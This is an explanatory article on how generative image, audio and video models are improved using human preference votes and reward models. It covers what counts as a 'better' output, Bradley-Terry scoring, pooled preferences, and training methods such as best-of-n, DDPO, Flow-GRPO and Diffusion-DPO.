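# Preference-Based Improvement of Generated Images, Audio and Video: What Counts as a Better Output

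## Conditional generation and preference comparisons

A generative model is a program that learns from a large collection of images, recordings or videos and then produces new ones. Most people use conditional models, which produce a picture, sound or video in response to an input, usually a sentence. Developers often improve these models by showing raters two outputs for the same request and recording which one each rater prefers. They then change the model, or the way they run it, so that it produces more outputs like the ones raters preferred. This may not give users more of what they asked for, because a rater may pick the prettier of two pictures without checking either against the request.

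### What a conditional generator is

A conditional generator is a probability distribution p(x | c), read as "the probability of x given c", where c is the conditioning input supplied by the user and x is an output. The generator produces each output by drawing x at random from the distribution for that c, so the same input can give different outputs.

In text-to-image generation, c is a written prompt such as "a plain white mug on a table, nothing else", and x is a picture. The prompt specifies which objects should appear but leaves open the camera angle, the light and the wood of the table. Text-to-music generation leaves even more open, since a prompt such as "a slow piano piece for a rainy evening" describes several minutes of sound in eight words.

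Other inputs constrain the output much more. In image restoration, c is a damaged picture and x is a repaired one. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, write the damage as y = A(x) + noise, where x is the original picture, A is an operation such as blurring or removing a patch, and y is the damaged picture. Infinitely many originals may fit the same y, but a good repair has to keep everything that survived. In instruction-based editing, c is a source image and a written instruction, such as a photograph of a kitchen with "make the walls green". Leaving the rest of the kitchen as it was, including the kettle, matters as much as changing the walls.

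*SALSA-V* (Dellali, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2025) generates soundtracks for silent video. Its uses include Foley, the footsteps, doors and other everyday sounds that film technicians add after shooting. As *MMAudio-LABEL* (2026) explains, the generator has to infer plausible sound events from what is visible and also place them at the right moments. The footage fixes the timing almost completely but the sound itself only loosely. For example, many different crunches could suit a footstep on gravel, as long as they don't come half a second late.

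### From noise to an output

Many current generators of images, audio and video are diffusion models. In training, a program adds random noise to a real picture, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that nothing of the picture remains. A neural network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the picture's caption, and learns to predict the clean picture. To generate a picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step, using the network's prediction and the user's prompt. The rough layout appears before the fine detail.

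Flow models work in nearly the same way but are described differently. The network learns a velocity, which is the direction and speed at which a partly noisy picture x should move at time t. To generate a picture, the system starts from noise and solves dx/dt = v(x, t, c). *Advances in Diffusion-Based Generative Compression* (2026) notes that when the starting noise is Gaussian (drawn from a bell curve), the two approaches are equivalent up to a rescaling of time and a choice of noise schedule. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) sets out to improve two flow models, FLUX.2 [dev] and Ideogram 4, which it runs with 50 and 48 steps per picture respectively. SALSA-V can produce its audio in as few as eight steps. In both families the starting noise is a source of variety, so the same prompt with different noise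 might produce the mug with its handle on the other side.

A good generator should produce this variety, because most inputs have more than one right answer. *Conditional Generative Models*, a chapter of a computer-vision textbook, gives the example of a black-and-white photograph of a T-shirt that comes in teal and pink. Both colours are equally likely, and the photograph doesn't show which one the shirt was. A model that has to give one answer and minimises its squared error will predict the average of the two colours, which is grey, a colour the shirt doesn't come in.

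If teal is −1, pink is +1 and grey is 0, a model that picks teal or pink at random is exactly right half the time and off by 2 the other half, so its average squared error is 2. The grey answer is always off by 1, so its average squared error is 1. The grey shirt scores better by this measure, even though it is impossible and the teal and pink shirts are plausible. Colouring each pixel separately doesn't help either, because the shirt comes out in patches of teal and pink where the probabilities are close to one half. Distance from a reference picture is therefore a poor definition of "better" when an input has many acceptable outputs, and something else has to rank them.

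Ordinary training fits p(x | c) to the pictures that happened to accompany such captions, good and bad alike, so it doesn't supply the ranking. Classifier-free guidance lets developers adjust how closely the output follows the prompt. At each step the system makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and combines them as ω × (with) + (1 − ω) × (without). At ω = 1 the prompt has its ordinary influence. Above 1 the output follows the prompt more closely, and outputs typically also become more alike. Raising ω can make the mug more recognizable as a mug, but ω doesn't encode what people like. Lai and colleagues distinguish control, which means meeting the condition, from alignment, which means meeting human preference under that condition, and note that a sample can be "on-condition but off-preference".

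### Preference judgements and reward models

Suppose a generator has produced two pictures for the mug prompt. The first shows a white mug on a table in flat light, a little off centre, with nothing else in the frame. It follows the prompt exactly but is dull. The second has soft window light, a beautiful glaze on the mug, and a vase of flowers next to it.

A preference judgement is a choice between two or more outputs for the same conditioning input. The input must be the same because if one picture showed a mug and the other a sunset, the choice would mix the quality of the pictures with the appeal of their subjects. People find it far easier to choose between pictures of a mug than to grade a single picture or write down in advance what a good one must contain. However, each choice provides very little information, since it records only which picture was preferred, and not by how much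 or why.

A reward model is a second neural network that turns many such choices into a score. It takes an output together with its conditioning input and returns a single number. Training on pairs that people have judged adjusts the model until the winners tend to score higher than the losers. A standard formula links the gap between two scores to the share of votes that each picture should receive. The trained model can then score pictures that no person has looked at, which makes it useful but is also a reason to be careful with it.

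Ban and colleagues trained a reward model on around 5 million votes from a website run by their employer, Arena Intelligence, where users compare the outputs of two models without knowing which model made which. Users cast these votes between April 2025 and June 2026 on pictures from more than 100 text-to-image models, and the count excludes careless voters and poor prompts, which the researchers filtered out. They started from Qwen3.6-27B, an existing model that reads both text and images, and added one small layer that outputs the score. They also slightly shifted the colours of the training pictures and added noise, to make the score less dependent on such superficial properties. They say the model captures overall visual quality, composition and aesthetics but does not explicitly check whether the picture follows the prompt.

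Some reward models do not learn from votes. To measure faithfulness, the degree to which an output contains what the user asked for, Ban and colleagues had a language model break each prompt into yes-or-no questions, 18 on average. A judge model, which is a vision-language model, then answered the questions for each picture, and the score was the share answered "yes". For the mug, the questions would ask whether there is a mug, whether it is white, whether it is plain, whether there is a table, and whether the mug is on it. Both pictures would pass every question, because none of them checks for additions such as an unwanted vase. Ban and colleagues therefore wrote a further set of questions about unwanted additions.

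### Three ways to get a better picture

The simplest way to get a better output is to generate several and keep the best, judged by eye or by a score. The scored version, called best-of-n, draws n outputs, scores each, and returns the one with the highest score. The generator does not change. Each request takes about n times as much compute, and selection can only return outputs the generator already produces. If one picture in 200 shows a well-lit mug with nothing beside it, four draws will include such a picture about 2% of the time, and a hundred draws about 39%.

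Retraining changes the distribution p(x | c) so that a single draw is more likely to be good. Usually, the generator produces pictures, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring pictures more probable, often with a KL penalty, which discourages the generator from drifting far from its original behaviour. Other methods skip the reward model and train directly on the judged pairs. Ban and colleagues generated 1,152 pictures in each of 150 training rounds, or about 173,000 in total. The developer does most of the computation before anyone uses the model. The developer also takes on most of the risk, because a fault in the score that would otherwise spoil an occasional selection can, after retraining, show up in the pictures of everyone who uses the model.

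The remaining possibility is revision, in which the system builds on its first output. A judge model may give the generator a list of what is wrong with the picture, or a language model may rewrite the prompt and start again. In the notation above, the second draw comes from a distribution with a c that now includes the first picture, the criticism or the new wording. Revision can fix a particular fault without retraining, but it can also replace the user's request with a different one.

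*POET* (2025), a work on automatic prompt rewriting, contains a small example of that danger. One case study follows a prompt for a city skyline behind a visual novel, a story game told in text and pictures. By the sixth round, the prompt also includes dusk, neon, an ornate interface, anime-style characters and dialogue boxes. *POET* also reports that a rewriter aimed at aesthetics in some cases matched image to text less well than a general-purpose one. These are individual examples and don't show how often this happens. Ban and colleagues took a sensible precaution in their evaluation. They let a language model expand each prompt for the generator, but gave the judge model that compared the pictures only the user's original words.

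### Which mug is better, and for whom

Lai and colleagues use the dull mug as an example of an output that meets the condition but misses the preference, and the mug with flowers is the reverse. Which mug counts as the improvement depends first on how one reads the prompt, and people who build reward models have had to settle this in practice.

Ban and colleagues sorted their training prompts by how much freedom the user seemed to allow. A "strict" prompt allows only the contents it lists, such as a pixel-art spaceship seen from above "with no background". An "open" prompt, such as "cat in red moccasins", invites embellishment, and "neutral" prompts lie in between. Of about 10,000 prompts, a language model labelled 3,140 strict, 4,443 neutral and 2,405 open. They penalised unrequested extras only for strict prompts, because they considered adding a woman or some flowers to an Impressionist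 country road a legitimate choice. By this rule, adding flowers beside the mug would be a fault, because that prompt says "nothing else". The proportions can't be assumed to hold for users in general, because Ban and colleagues had already removed very short prompts, which are often open.

Even this sorting is partly guesswork. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts themselves, and their labels agreed with the automatic ones in 77.8% of cases. On the narrower question of whether a prompt was strict, agreement rose to 89.5%, so they and the classifier disagreed on roughly one prompt in ten about whether additions would be a fault. The researchers' own labels were also inferences, since nobody asked the people who wrote the prompts what they had wanted.

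Those people also want different things. A shopkeeper who needs a catalogue photograph has to remove the vase, so the second picture is worse for her despite its lovely light. Someone who typed "nothing else" without much thought and wanted a nice picture for a wall may be delighted with it. A paid rater, who doesn't need a picture of a mug, sees the two side by side for a few seconds and may choose the more beautiful one.

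A reward model may have the same bias. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts that deliberately ask for ugly or low-quality images and found that reward models penalised such images even when they matched the prompt perfectly. Their cases are more extreme than a badly lit mug, since the user in them wants ugliness, whereas hardly anyone wants flat light. But a reward model that puts general attractiveness above an explicit request, as they describe, would also favour the flowers.

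The second mug picture also differs from the first in two ways, the light and the flowers. A picture with the window light and no vase would probably satisfy both the shopkeeper and the rater, but a vote for the second picture doesn't show which change led to it. If most of the votes in a collection come from pairs like this one, a reward model can't separate the two features and will learn to score both highly. A generator trained on that score may then start adding flowers when a mug's owner asked for only the mug.

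## Definitions of an improved output

Whether adding flowers to a picture of a mug improves it depends on what the user wanted, so a researcher who reports an improvement has to define the term. Four definitions are common. One output may be better than another because it is closer to a known target, because it is more faithful to the conditioning input, or because people who see both outputs beside the same input prefer it. The fourth definition applies to batches of outputs, where one batch may serve users better than another because it is more varied. A change to a generator can improve its outputs by one definition and worsen them by another.

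### Closeness to a known target

Suppose the shopkeeper has a blurred copy of a good photograph of her mug and wants a program to sharpen it. Developers test such programs by blurring intact photographs, so they have the original x to compare with the repair x̂. They choose a distance Δ(x, x̂), such as the average squared difference between pixel values, and count the repair with the smaller distance as the improved one. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, call the average of this distance over many pictures the distortion. Measuring distortion requires no raters and very little computation.

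The mug prompt has no original image to match, and scoring outputs by their distance from a photograph with the same caption would give a good mug a lower score for having its handle on the other side. Closeness to a reference image is more useful in editing, where everything in the kitchen except the walls should match the source photograph.

Even when an original exists, the repair closest to it on average can look wrong. The grey T-shirt is one example. In general, the repair with the lowest average squared error is the average of all the originals that could have produced the damaged picture, weighted by how likely each one is. Blau and Michaeli added noise to images of handwritten digits and restored them this way. The results were blurry, although the original digits were crisp black and white.

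They also tried returning the single most probable original, so that the output could not be an average of several images. The collection contained 54,000 digits and 5,400 blank images. As the noise grew, this method returned blanks more and more often, because a blank was the best single guess for any one image. Although each answer was a possible image, the answers as a set looked nothing like the collection.

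### Accuracy against naturalness

Blau and Michaeli define perceptual quality as how closely the restored pictures, taken together, resemble natural ones. Imagine an observer who sees one picture at a time, equally likely to be real or restored, and has to say which. The best possible observer is right with probability

½ + ½ d(p_real, p_restored),

where d is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. A program that always makes the T-shirt grey gives itself away every time. One that picks teal or pink at random leaves the observer guessing, at 50%, even though half its shirts are the wrong colour.

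Blau and Michaeli define P(D) as the smallest gap between a program's output and natural pictures that is possible when average distortion is at most D. They prove that P(D) can only fall or stay level as D grows. For the usual measures of the gap, the curve is also convex, so it is steepest where distortion is near its minimum. Removing the last bit of distortion there causes a large loss of naturalness.

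The theorem holds for any distance, so replacing squared error with a more sophisticated one does not remove the conflict in general. Some distances favour natural pictures for a particular kind of picture and damage, but Blau and Michaeli show that an arbitrarily small change in either can end this. The exception is damage that a program can undo exactly, because the most accurate repair is then the original. In their experiments, distances that respond more to a picture's content than to its pixels seem to make the conflict milder.

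Perfect naturalness requires at most twice the minimum average squared error. A program can draw at random from the possible originals, according to each one's probability given the damaged picture. Its restored pictures then follow the natural distribution exactly, and its average squared error is twice the minimum. The T-shirt errors differ by the same factor, with 1 for grey and 2 for a random colour. An ideal conditional generator draws this way, so a developer who ranked programs by squared error would place it below one that produces blur.

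Blau and Michaeli plotted distortion against an automatic naturalness score for 16 programs that enlarge photographs fourfold. No program came close to doing well on both measures, and among the best programs, those with more natural results had more distortion. The theory has since spread to compression, where *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) treats file size, distortion and naturalness as a three-way trade-off.

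A natural-looking repair with invented grass is probably better for someone restoring a holiday photograph, but invented detail is dangerous for someone reading a medical scan. A rater who sees two repairs without the original can judge only how natural they look, and may well choose a sharp number plate with a wrong digit over a blurred one. Naturalness also doesn't depend on the input, so a program that discarded the damaged photograph and returned a random real one would score perfectly on it.

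### Faithfulness, question by question

When there is no original to compare an output with, the next best comparison is with the request. *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) developed an early version of the question-based score that Ban and colleagues use. Given the request "a wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean", a language model writes questions with expected answers, such as whether the dog is wet and what type of place this is. A second model answers the questions from the text alone, and the researchers discard those on which the two models disagree. A third model answers the remaining questions from the picture, and the score is the share of its answers that match the expected ones.

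To test the score, Hu and colleagues collected human ratings of 800 pictures made from 160 prompts. The score's rank correlation with those ratings was 0.60, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore, an older measure that compresses the prompt and the picture into one vector each and compares the two. The researchers asked raters to judge only whether the picture matched the text, not image quality. The result therefore supports the score as a measure of faithfulness to the prompt, but it is not evidence that people prefer high-scoring pictures.

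The wording of the questions matters. If the answer to "is there a blue motorcycle?" is no, either the motorcycle or the colour may be missing. Duplicate questions count one part of the prompt twice. The models answering the questions also sometimes contradicted themselves, answering that there was no motorcycle and then that the motorcycle was blue. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) addressed these problems by splitting the prompt into the smallest statements that a picture can make true or false, and linking each statement to those it depends on. If there is no motorcycle, the program skips the question about its colour.

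The way a developer counts dependent questions affects the score. On the five mug questions (a mug, white, plain, a table, the mug on the table), a picture of an empty table would get one out of two if the developer dropped the three questions that depend on there being a mug. Ban and colleagues count a question as failed when the one it depends on fails, so the picture would get one out of five. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), a benchmark of difficult prompts, lets the judge model answer "irrelevant" and counts that answer as zero by default.

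Writing good questions proved easier than answering them. Three experts checked the questions that Cho and colleagues' method produced for 30 prompts, and found that they covered everything in the prompts and that about 92% of them matched something in the prompts. But the best answering model's answers matched people's on only 73.8% of questions, and on under 14% of those about lettering in the picture. On prompts collected from real users, pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a widely used generator of the time, passed 89.7% of the questions according to that model's answers, but only 46.9% according to people's.

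Judge models have improved a lot since 2023, so these figures no longer show how well a judge can perform. A stronger judge would still not remove all of the disagreement, because some of it arose from users' prompts that asked for "highly detailed" or "elegant" pictures. People disagreed about whether a picture met those descriptions.

Exclusions are another difficulty. One prompt in Cho and colleagues' collection asked for a sign reading "no dogs", and the generated sign had other lettering as well. People answered no because they took the question to mean that the sign should read only "no dogs", while the model answered yes. The words "nothing else" in the mug prompt call for the same kind of reading. *DynEval* (2026), which presents a newer scoring model, still lists negation and counting among the failures of an earlier evaluator.

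Some requirements are obvious but absent from the prompt. *DEPICT* (2026) has a model answer each question twice, once from the picture and once from the prompt, and scores how well the answers agree. When answering from the prompt, the model has to work out what a correct picture should show, including things the prompt does not spell out. *FAGER* (2026) takes prompts that leave important facts unstated and writes questions about how the subject really looks, using reference material as evidence. Both catch mistakes that a literal checklist would miss, but they also judge the picture less by what the user wrote and more by what a model infers the user meant.

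If a sixth question about the mug covered unrequested additions, the dull mug would score six out of six and the mug with flowers five. The dull mug would then be the better output by faithfulness, and worse lighting wouldn't lower its score, because none of the questions are about light.

*FLUX-Reason-6M & PRISM-Bench* (2025) measured this kind of divergence by having a judge model score match and beauty separately. The generator Qwen-Image scored 54.3 for match and 68.9 for beauty on prompts that ask for lettering, but 83.8 for match and 65.1 for beauty on long prompts. The judge used the same beauty instructions for every prompt because the paper considers beauty a "universal property independent of specific prompt content". That view fits poorly with prompts that deliberately ask for something ugly.

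*DynEval* instead judges how well an image matches its prompt and how good it looks together, because two pictures with the same content can differ greatly in quality. A joint score may well be closer to people's overall impression, but when it rises, a developer can't tell whether the images match the prompts better or only look better.

### Preference as a number

Raters who compare two pictures for one prompt can weigh light, flowers and the words "nothing else" however they like. To turn their choices into a score, most researchers use a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Suppose that every output x has a score r(c, x) for the conditioning input c, and write x′ for the output that someone claims is better. Then

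P(x′ preferred to x | c) = σ(r(c, x′) − r(c, x)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

If the scores are equal, the gap is 0 and each picture gets half the votes. If x′ leads by 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Conversely, if 73 of 100 raters choose the mug with flowers, its score is about 1 higher than that of the dull mug. Gaps also add up, so if a third picture beats the one with flowers by 73% to 27%, the model predicts that it will beat the dull mug 88% of the time, even if no one has compared those two.

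To train a reward model on recorded votes, the program computes a penalty of −log σ(r(c, winner) − r(c, loser)) for each vote. The penalty is 0.31 when the model scores the winner 1 point above the loser and 1.31 when it scores the winner 1 point below, so training changes the model mostly in response to pairs it ranks wrongly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on differences in reward.

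Only the differences enter the formula, which limits what votes can reveal. Take any function f of the conditioning input and define a new score r*(c, x) = r(c, x) + f(c). The new gap is

r*(c, x′) − r*(c, x) = r(c, x′) + f(c) − r(c, x) − f(c) = r(c, x′) − r(c, x).

Adding the same number to the scores of both pictures leaves the predicted preference unchanged. For this reason, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) treat scores that differ only in this way as equivalent in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Scores of 1 and 2 for the two mugs fit the votes exactly as well as 101 and 102, or −50 and −49. One picture could therefore win 73% of the votes whether both were superb or both were dreadful.

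This is harmless in some uses. Best-of-n compares pictures for a single prompt, and f(c) shifts all their scores equally. Rafailov and colleagues show that the shift also doesn't change which generator is optimal when training combines the reward with a KL penalty. But the votes don't support a rule such as "show the user only pictures that score above 3", or the claim that a bridge scoring 5 is a better picture than a mug scoring 2. Similarly, a system that revises its own output with the aim of never doing worse than its last pass can succeed while all its pictures remain poor.

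A trained network returns a number for every picture, but the level of that number comes from the network's starting weights and from conventions like shifting all scores to average zero. To learn whether a picture is good enough, someone has to ask a different question, such as whether the shopkeeper would put it in her catalogue.

The gap in score between two pictures is also uncertain if no chain of comparisons connects them. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, makes such a chain a condition for determining the scores up to a common shift. If raters compare mug A only with B and mug C only with D, the votes don't show how the two pairs rank against each other. Reward models partly avoid this problem because a network that has learned to score window light highly in one picture can recognise it in another. *ResponseRank* (2025) argues that a looser form of the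 limit still applies, since a model can compare outputs meaningfully only if similar comparisons in the training data link them. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) adds that the classical results concern players with separate ratings and do not carry over directly to a single network that scores every output.

The gap may also measure something other than benefit. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of a vote (which the Bradley-Terry model takes to be the gap) as an attention factor times the difference in real value, plus a default leaning towards one option. Suppose that raters, if they thought about it, would find the mug with flowers worse by 1. They give the question half their attention, and at first glance they lean towards colourful pictures by 1.5. The log-odds are 0.5 × (−1) + 1.5 = 1, and the flowers win 73% of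 the votes. Fully attentive raters who valued the flowers at +1 would produce the same result. Neither more votes of the same kind nor a larger reward model can separate the two explanations. A researcher would have to vary something, such as how long raters look or whether they must first reread the prompt.

### Pooling people who want different things

So far r has stood for the taste of one person, or of many people who agree. A collection of votes mixes those of the shopkeeper and the man who wants a picture for his wall, and the reward model's input is only the prompt and the pictures. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for whatever affects the choices but is missing from the model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions the rater received.

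They prove that, with unlimited votes spread evenly over all pairs, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is the average share of votes that an output wins against the others. This can produce odd results. In an invented example with four pictures of mugs, A shows a dull mug, B shows one with flowers, and C and D show plain mugs that everyone finds slightly worse than A. From best to worst, 60% of raters rank them B, A, C, D, and 40% rank them A, C, D, B.

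| Picture | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, dull mug | – | 40% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| B, with flowers | 60% | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Picture B wins 60% of the votes against picture A, but the reward model scores A higher. Without pictures C and D in the collection, the model would have scored B higher. People's preferences are the same in both cases, so a score learned from pooled votes depends partly on which other pictures were in the collection.

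Votes also don't measure how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Training on their votes makes the chatbot leave the grant out, so the minority miss information they need to afford university because the majority found it slightly annoying.

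The same thing can happen with the mug. Suppose that adding flowers gives 70% of users a benefit of 1 unit each, and costs the other 30%, who are in the shopkeeper's position, 4 units each. Siththaranjan and colleagues' basic model has everyone always vote for what suits them better, and the flowers would then get 70%. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, more realistically give every user a Bradley-Terry model of their own, so that people sometimes vote against their own interest when little is at stake. The win rate is the average over users:

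0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−4) = 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 ≈ 0.517.

The change wins about 52% of the votes, but its average benefit to users is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5. A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes would score the flowers 0.07 higher. Gölz and colleagues call the person described by such a model a "mythical user", who in this case slightly prefers the change even though it harms real users on average.

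If the flowers lowered the minority's utility by 40 units instead of 4, the change would still win 51.2% of the votes, because people who already vote against it 98% of the time can raise that by only 2 points. Gölz and colleagues generalize this into a bound, where all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and β measures how reliably votes follow them. If each user votes only once, any method of learning from the votes has some population for which the best available choice gives users at least about β/2 times the average utility that the method achieves. At β = 5, that is a factor of about 2.5. The bound grows with β because more reliable voters choose the better option nearly every time, whether the difference is large or small, so it is harder to infer from their votes how strongly they feel.

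These are worst cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking agrees with average benefit if the differences between raters amount to random noise of the same kind for every picture. The flowers break that condition because opinions about them are split, as opinions about sharp focus probably are not. The calculation also assumes that one unit of benefit means the same to the shopkeeper as to the man with the wall, which votes can't establish. Averaging isn't obviously the right rule either. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

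Adding information to the conditioning input solves part of the problem. Including "for a product catalogue" in a prompt makes some of the hidden context explicit, and a reward model could then learn separate scores for images in catalogues and images on walls. For cases where nobody recorded the context, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a model that predicts a spread of scores for each output instead of a single number. A developer can take a wide spread as a warning that people may be judging the output by different standards.

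### Better as a set

When users want different things and the generator has no information about which user is asking, it can offer several pictures. Suppose 70% of users who request a picture of a mug want window light and 30% want flat catalogue light. One generator always produces window light, while another produces each kind half the time. With a single picture, the first satisfies 70% of users and the second 50%. With four pictures, the first still satisfies 70%, while the second gives a user at least one picture of the wanted kind with probability 1 − (½)⁴, or about 94%.

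If most people prefer pictures with window light, votes on single pairs would favour a generator that always uses it. A rater who sees only one picture from each generator can't tell that one generator's pictures all look the same. Faithfulness questions don't detect this repetition either, because each picture is scored separately.

Variety alone is easy to get, since a generator that ignored the prompt could still produce very different images. *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models* (2024) therefore measured variety together with match to the prompt and realism, while changing settings that improve one but worsen another. The newer models of the time did better on match and realism but markedly worse on variety. On a set of pictures from different parts of the world, however, the first version of latent diffusion tended to do better than later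 models on all three measures.

Pictures can also be alike because a model habitually adds something the user didn't request. A sunset behind the mug might be a pleasant surprise once, but would be a nuisance in every picture. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) measures such habits by having a judge model answer four yes-or-no questions about unrequested styles for every test picture. A developer can then see how often a style appears across hundreds of prompts that don't specify it.

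## How generators are trained on a preference score, and why the gains can reverse

After defining a better output and choosing a score to represent it, a developer still has to get higher-scoring outputs from the generator. Best-of-n does this without retraining, by generating several outputs and keeping the one that scores highest. Methods that retrain the generator differ in what they require of the score and how closely they keep the generator to its original behaviour. In both cases, the score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what users want. If the developer optimises it too far, the score can keep rising while the images get worse.

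### Selecting the best of n

We can measure how far keeping the best of n pictures departs from the original generator by using u, the share of the generator's possible pictures for a prompt that score lower than a given picture. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but for the best of n draws its probability density is n·u^(n−1), which is increasingly concentrated near 1 as n grows.

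The usual measure of the distance between a new distribution p and the original p_ref is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ p_ref) = average, over x drawn from p, of log( p(x | c) / p_ref(x | c) ).

For best-of-n, the ratio inside the logarithm is n·u^(n−1), and the average of log u is −1/n. The divergence is therefore

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. With n = 256, it is 4.55 nats, but this requires sixteen times as much computation.

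Since u cannot exceed 1, the ratio cannot exceed n, so best-of-16 makes any picture at most 16 times as likely as before. Suppose the generator produces a certain garbled picture once in a million draws, and the reward model gives it a very high score. Users of best-of-16 will see it at most 16 times in a million requests, but retraining puts no such limit on how often it can appear.

### What a KL penalty aims for

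A developer who retrains a generator usually wants a higher reward without large changes in everything else. The standard way to express this is to look for the distribution p that maximises

J(p) = average of r(c, x) over x drawn from p − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref),

where β is the price of each nat of divergence. The best p has an exact form. Define

p*(x | c) = p_ref(x | c) × exp(r(c, x)/β) / Z(c),

where Z(c) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

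r(c, x) = β log( p*(x | c) / p_ref(x | c) ) + β log Z(c).

Putting this expression for r into J and collecting terms leaves

J(p) = β log Z(c) − β × KL(p ‖ p*).

Z(c) does not depend on p. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so J is largest when p = p*. In the ideal tuned generator, each picture's probability is its original probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

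A low β turns a moderate majority preference into nearly uniform output. Suppose that the original generator produces the dull mug and the mug with flowers equally often, and that the flowers score higher by 1. The tuned generator's odds in favour of the flowers are then exp(1/β). At β = 1 the odds are 2.7 to 1, so 73% of these pictures have flowers, which is also the share of raters who prefer them under the Bradley-Terry formula. At β = 0.2 the odds are 148 to 1, so the 27% of raters who prefer the dull mug would get it less than once in a hundred requests.

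### Passing the score back through the generator

A reward model is a neural network, so a program can calculate how its score would change if any pixel changed slightly. Some training methods continue that calculation into the generator. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, write their shared objective as maximising the average of

r( x₀(x_T, c; θ), c ),

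where x_T is the starting noise, θ stands for the generator's weights and x₀ is the finished picture. The program generates a picture, scores it, works out how each pixel affects the score and how each weight affects the pixels, and then moves the weights in the direction that raises the score. This list of directions is the gradient.

Tracing a gradient through 50 denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so two methods from 2023 trace it through only some of them. ReFL stops at a randomly chosen late step, predicts the finished picture in one jump, and adjusts the weights using the gradient through that step alone. DRaFT-K generates the whole picture but traces the gradient through only the last K steps, and Kim and Sim use K = 1. Late steps settle fine detail, so both methods most directly affect texture and colour. They can still change the layout, because the network uses the same weights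 at every step.

These methods get a lot of information from each picture because they learn which direction to change every pixel. But they need a score with a usable gradient, so they can't use a program that just counts misspelled words. The objective above also has no penalty for moving away from the original generator.

### Making successful steps more likely

DDPO, also from 2023, needs only the value of the score. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and makes those that led to high rewards more probable. Raising the probability of high-scoring pictures directly would require computing the probability that a diffusion model produces a particular finished picture, which takes a great deal of computation. The probability of a single denoising step is much easier to compute, because the program adds Gaussian noise to a mean predicted by the network, and the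 probability of the result follows from the bell curve.

DDPO therefore treats every denoising step as an action. It changes the weights in the direction

Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) × r(c, x₀),

where ∇_θ is the gradient with respect to the weights. A high final score makes every step that led to the picture more probable. The reward arrives only at the end, so a step that spoiled the handle of the mug gets the same credit as one that improved the light. The program needs many pictures to average out such accidents.

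Flow models pose a further difficulty. Once the program has drawn the starting noise, the usual way of sampling is deterministic, so no step has any alternatives to make more or less likely. Flow-GRPO (2025) adds randomness. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, give its sampling rule, with time t running from 1 (noise) to 0 (picture), as

dx = [ v + (σ²/2t)(x + (1 − t)v) ] dt + σ dw.

Here v is the network's velocity, dw is fresh random noise and σ is the noise's strength. The extra term in the brackets offsets the spread that the noise would add, so the finished pictures should follow the same distribution as they would without the noise.

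Flow-GRPO also converts each picture's score into an advantage by comparing it with the scores of a group of pictures generated for the same prompt, A = (its score − the group's average score) / (the standard deviation of the group's scores). Training then makes the steps that led to pictures with a positive advantage more likely, and those that led to pictures with a negative one less likely. Clipping removes the incentive to move a step's probability more than a set fraction in one update, and a KL penalty limits the total drift over many updates.

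### Training directly on judged pairs

The expression for r in terms of p* also leads to a method that has no separate reward model. In the Bradley-Terry formula for two pictures made for the same prompt, β log Z(c) cancels. The probability that people prefer the winner x_w to the loser x_l becomes

σ( β log( p*(x_w | c)/p_ref(x_w | c) ) − β log( p*(x_l | c)/p_ref(x_l | c) ) ).

Here σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley-Terry formula, no longer a noise strength. Direct preference optimization replaces p* with the generator being trained, p_θ, and minimises −log of this probability over the recorded votes. In the ideal case, a generator that fits the votes this way is the solution to the KL-penalised problem.

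The formula still contains the probability of a finished picture. Diffusion-DPO replaces it with the denoising error, as Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, explain, and FlowDPO does the same for flow models. The program adds noise to the winning picture and measures how badly the network in training predicts the right velocity. It subtracts the original network's error on the same noisy picture to get Δ_w, and obtains Δ_l from the losing picture in the same way. The loss is

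−log σ( −β(Δ_w − Δ_l) ).

At the start the two networks are identical, so both differences are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 100, and the error on the winner falls by 0.01 while the error on the loser rises by 0.01, the number in the outer bracket becomes 2 and the loss drops to 0.13. The loss drops by the same amount if both errors rise, by 0.01 on the winner and 0.03 on the loser, so the network can lower the loss while getting worse at both pictures.

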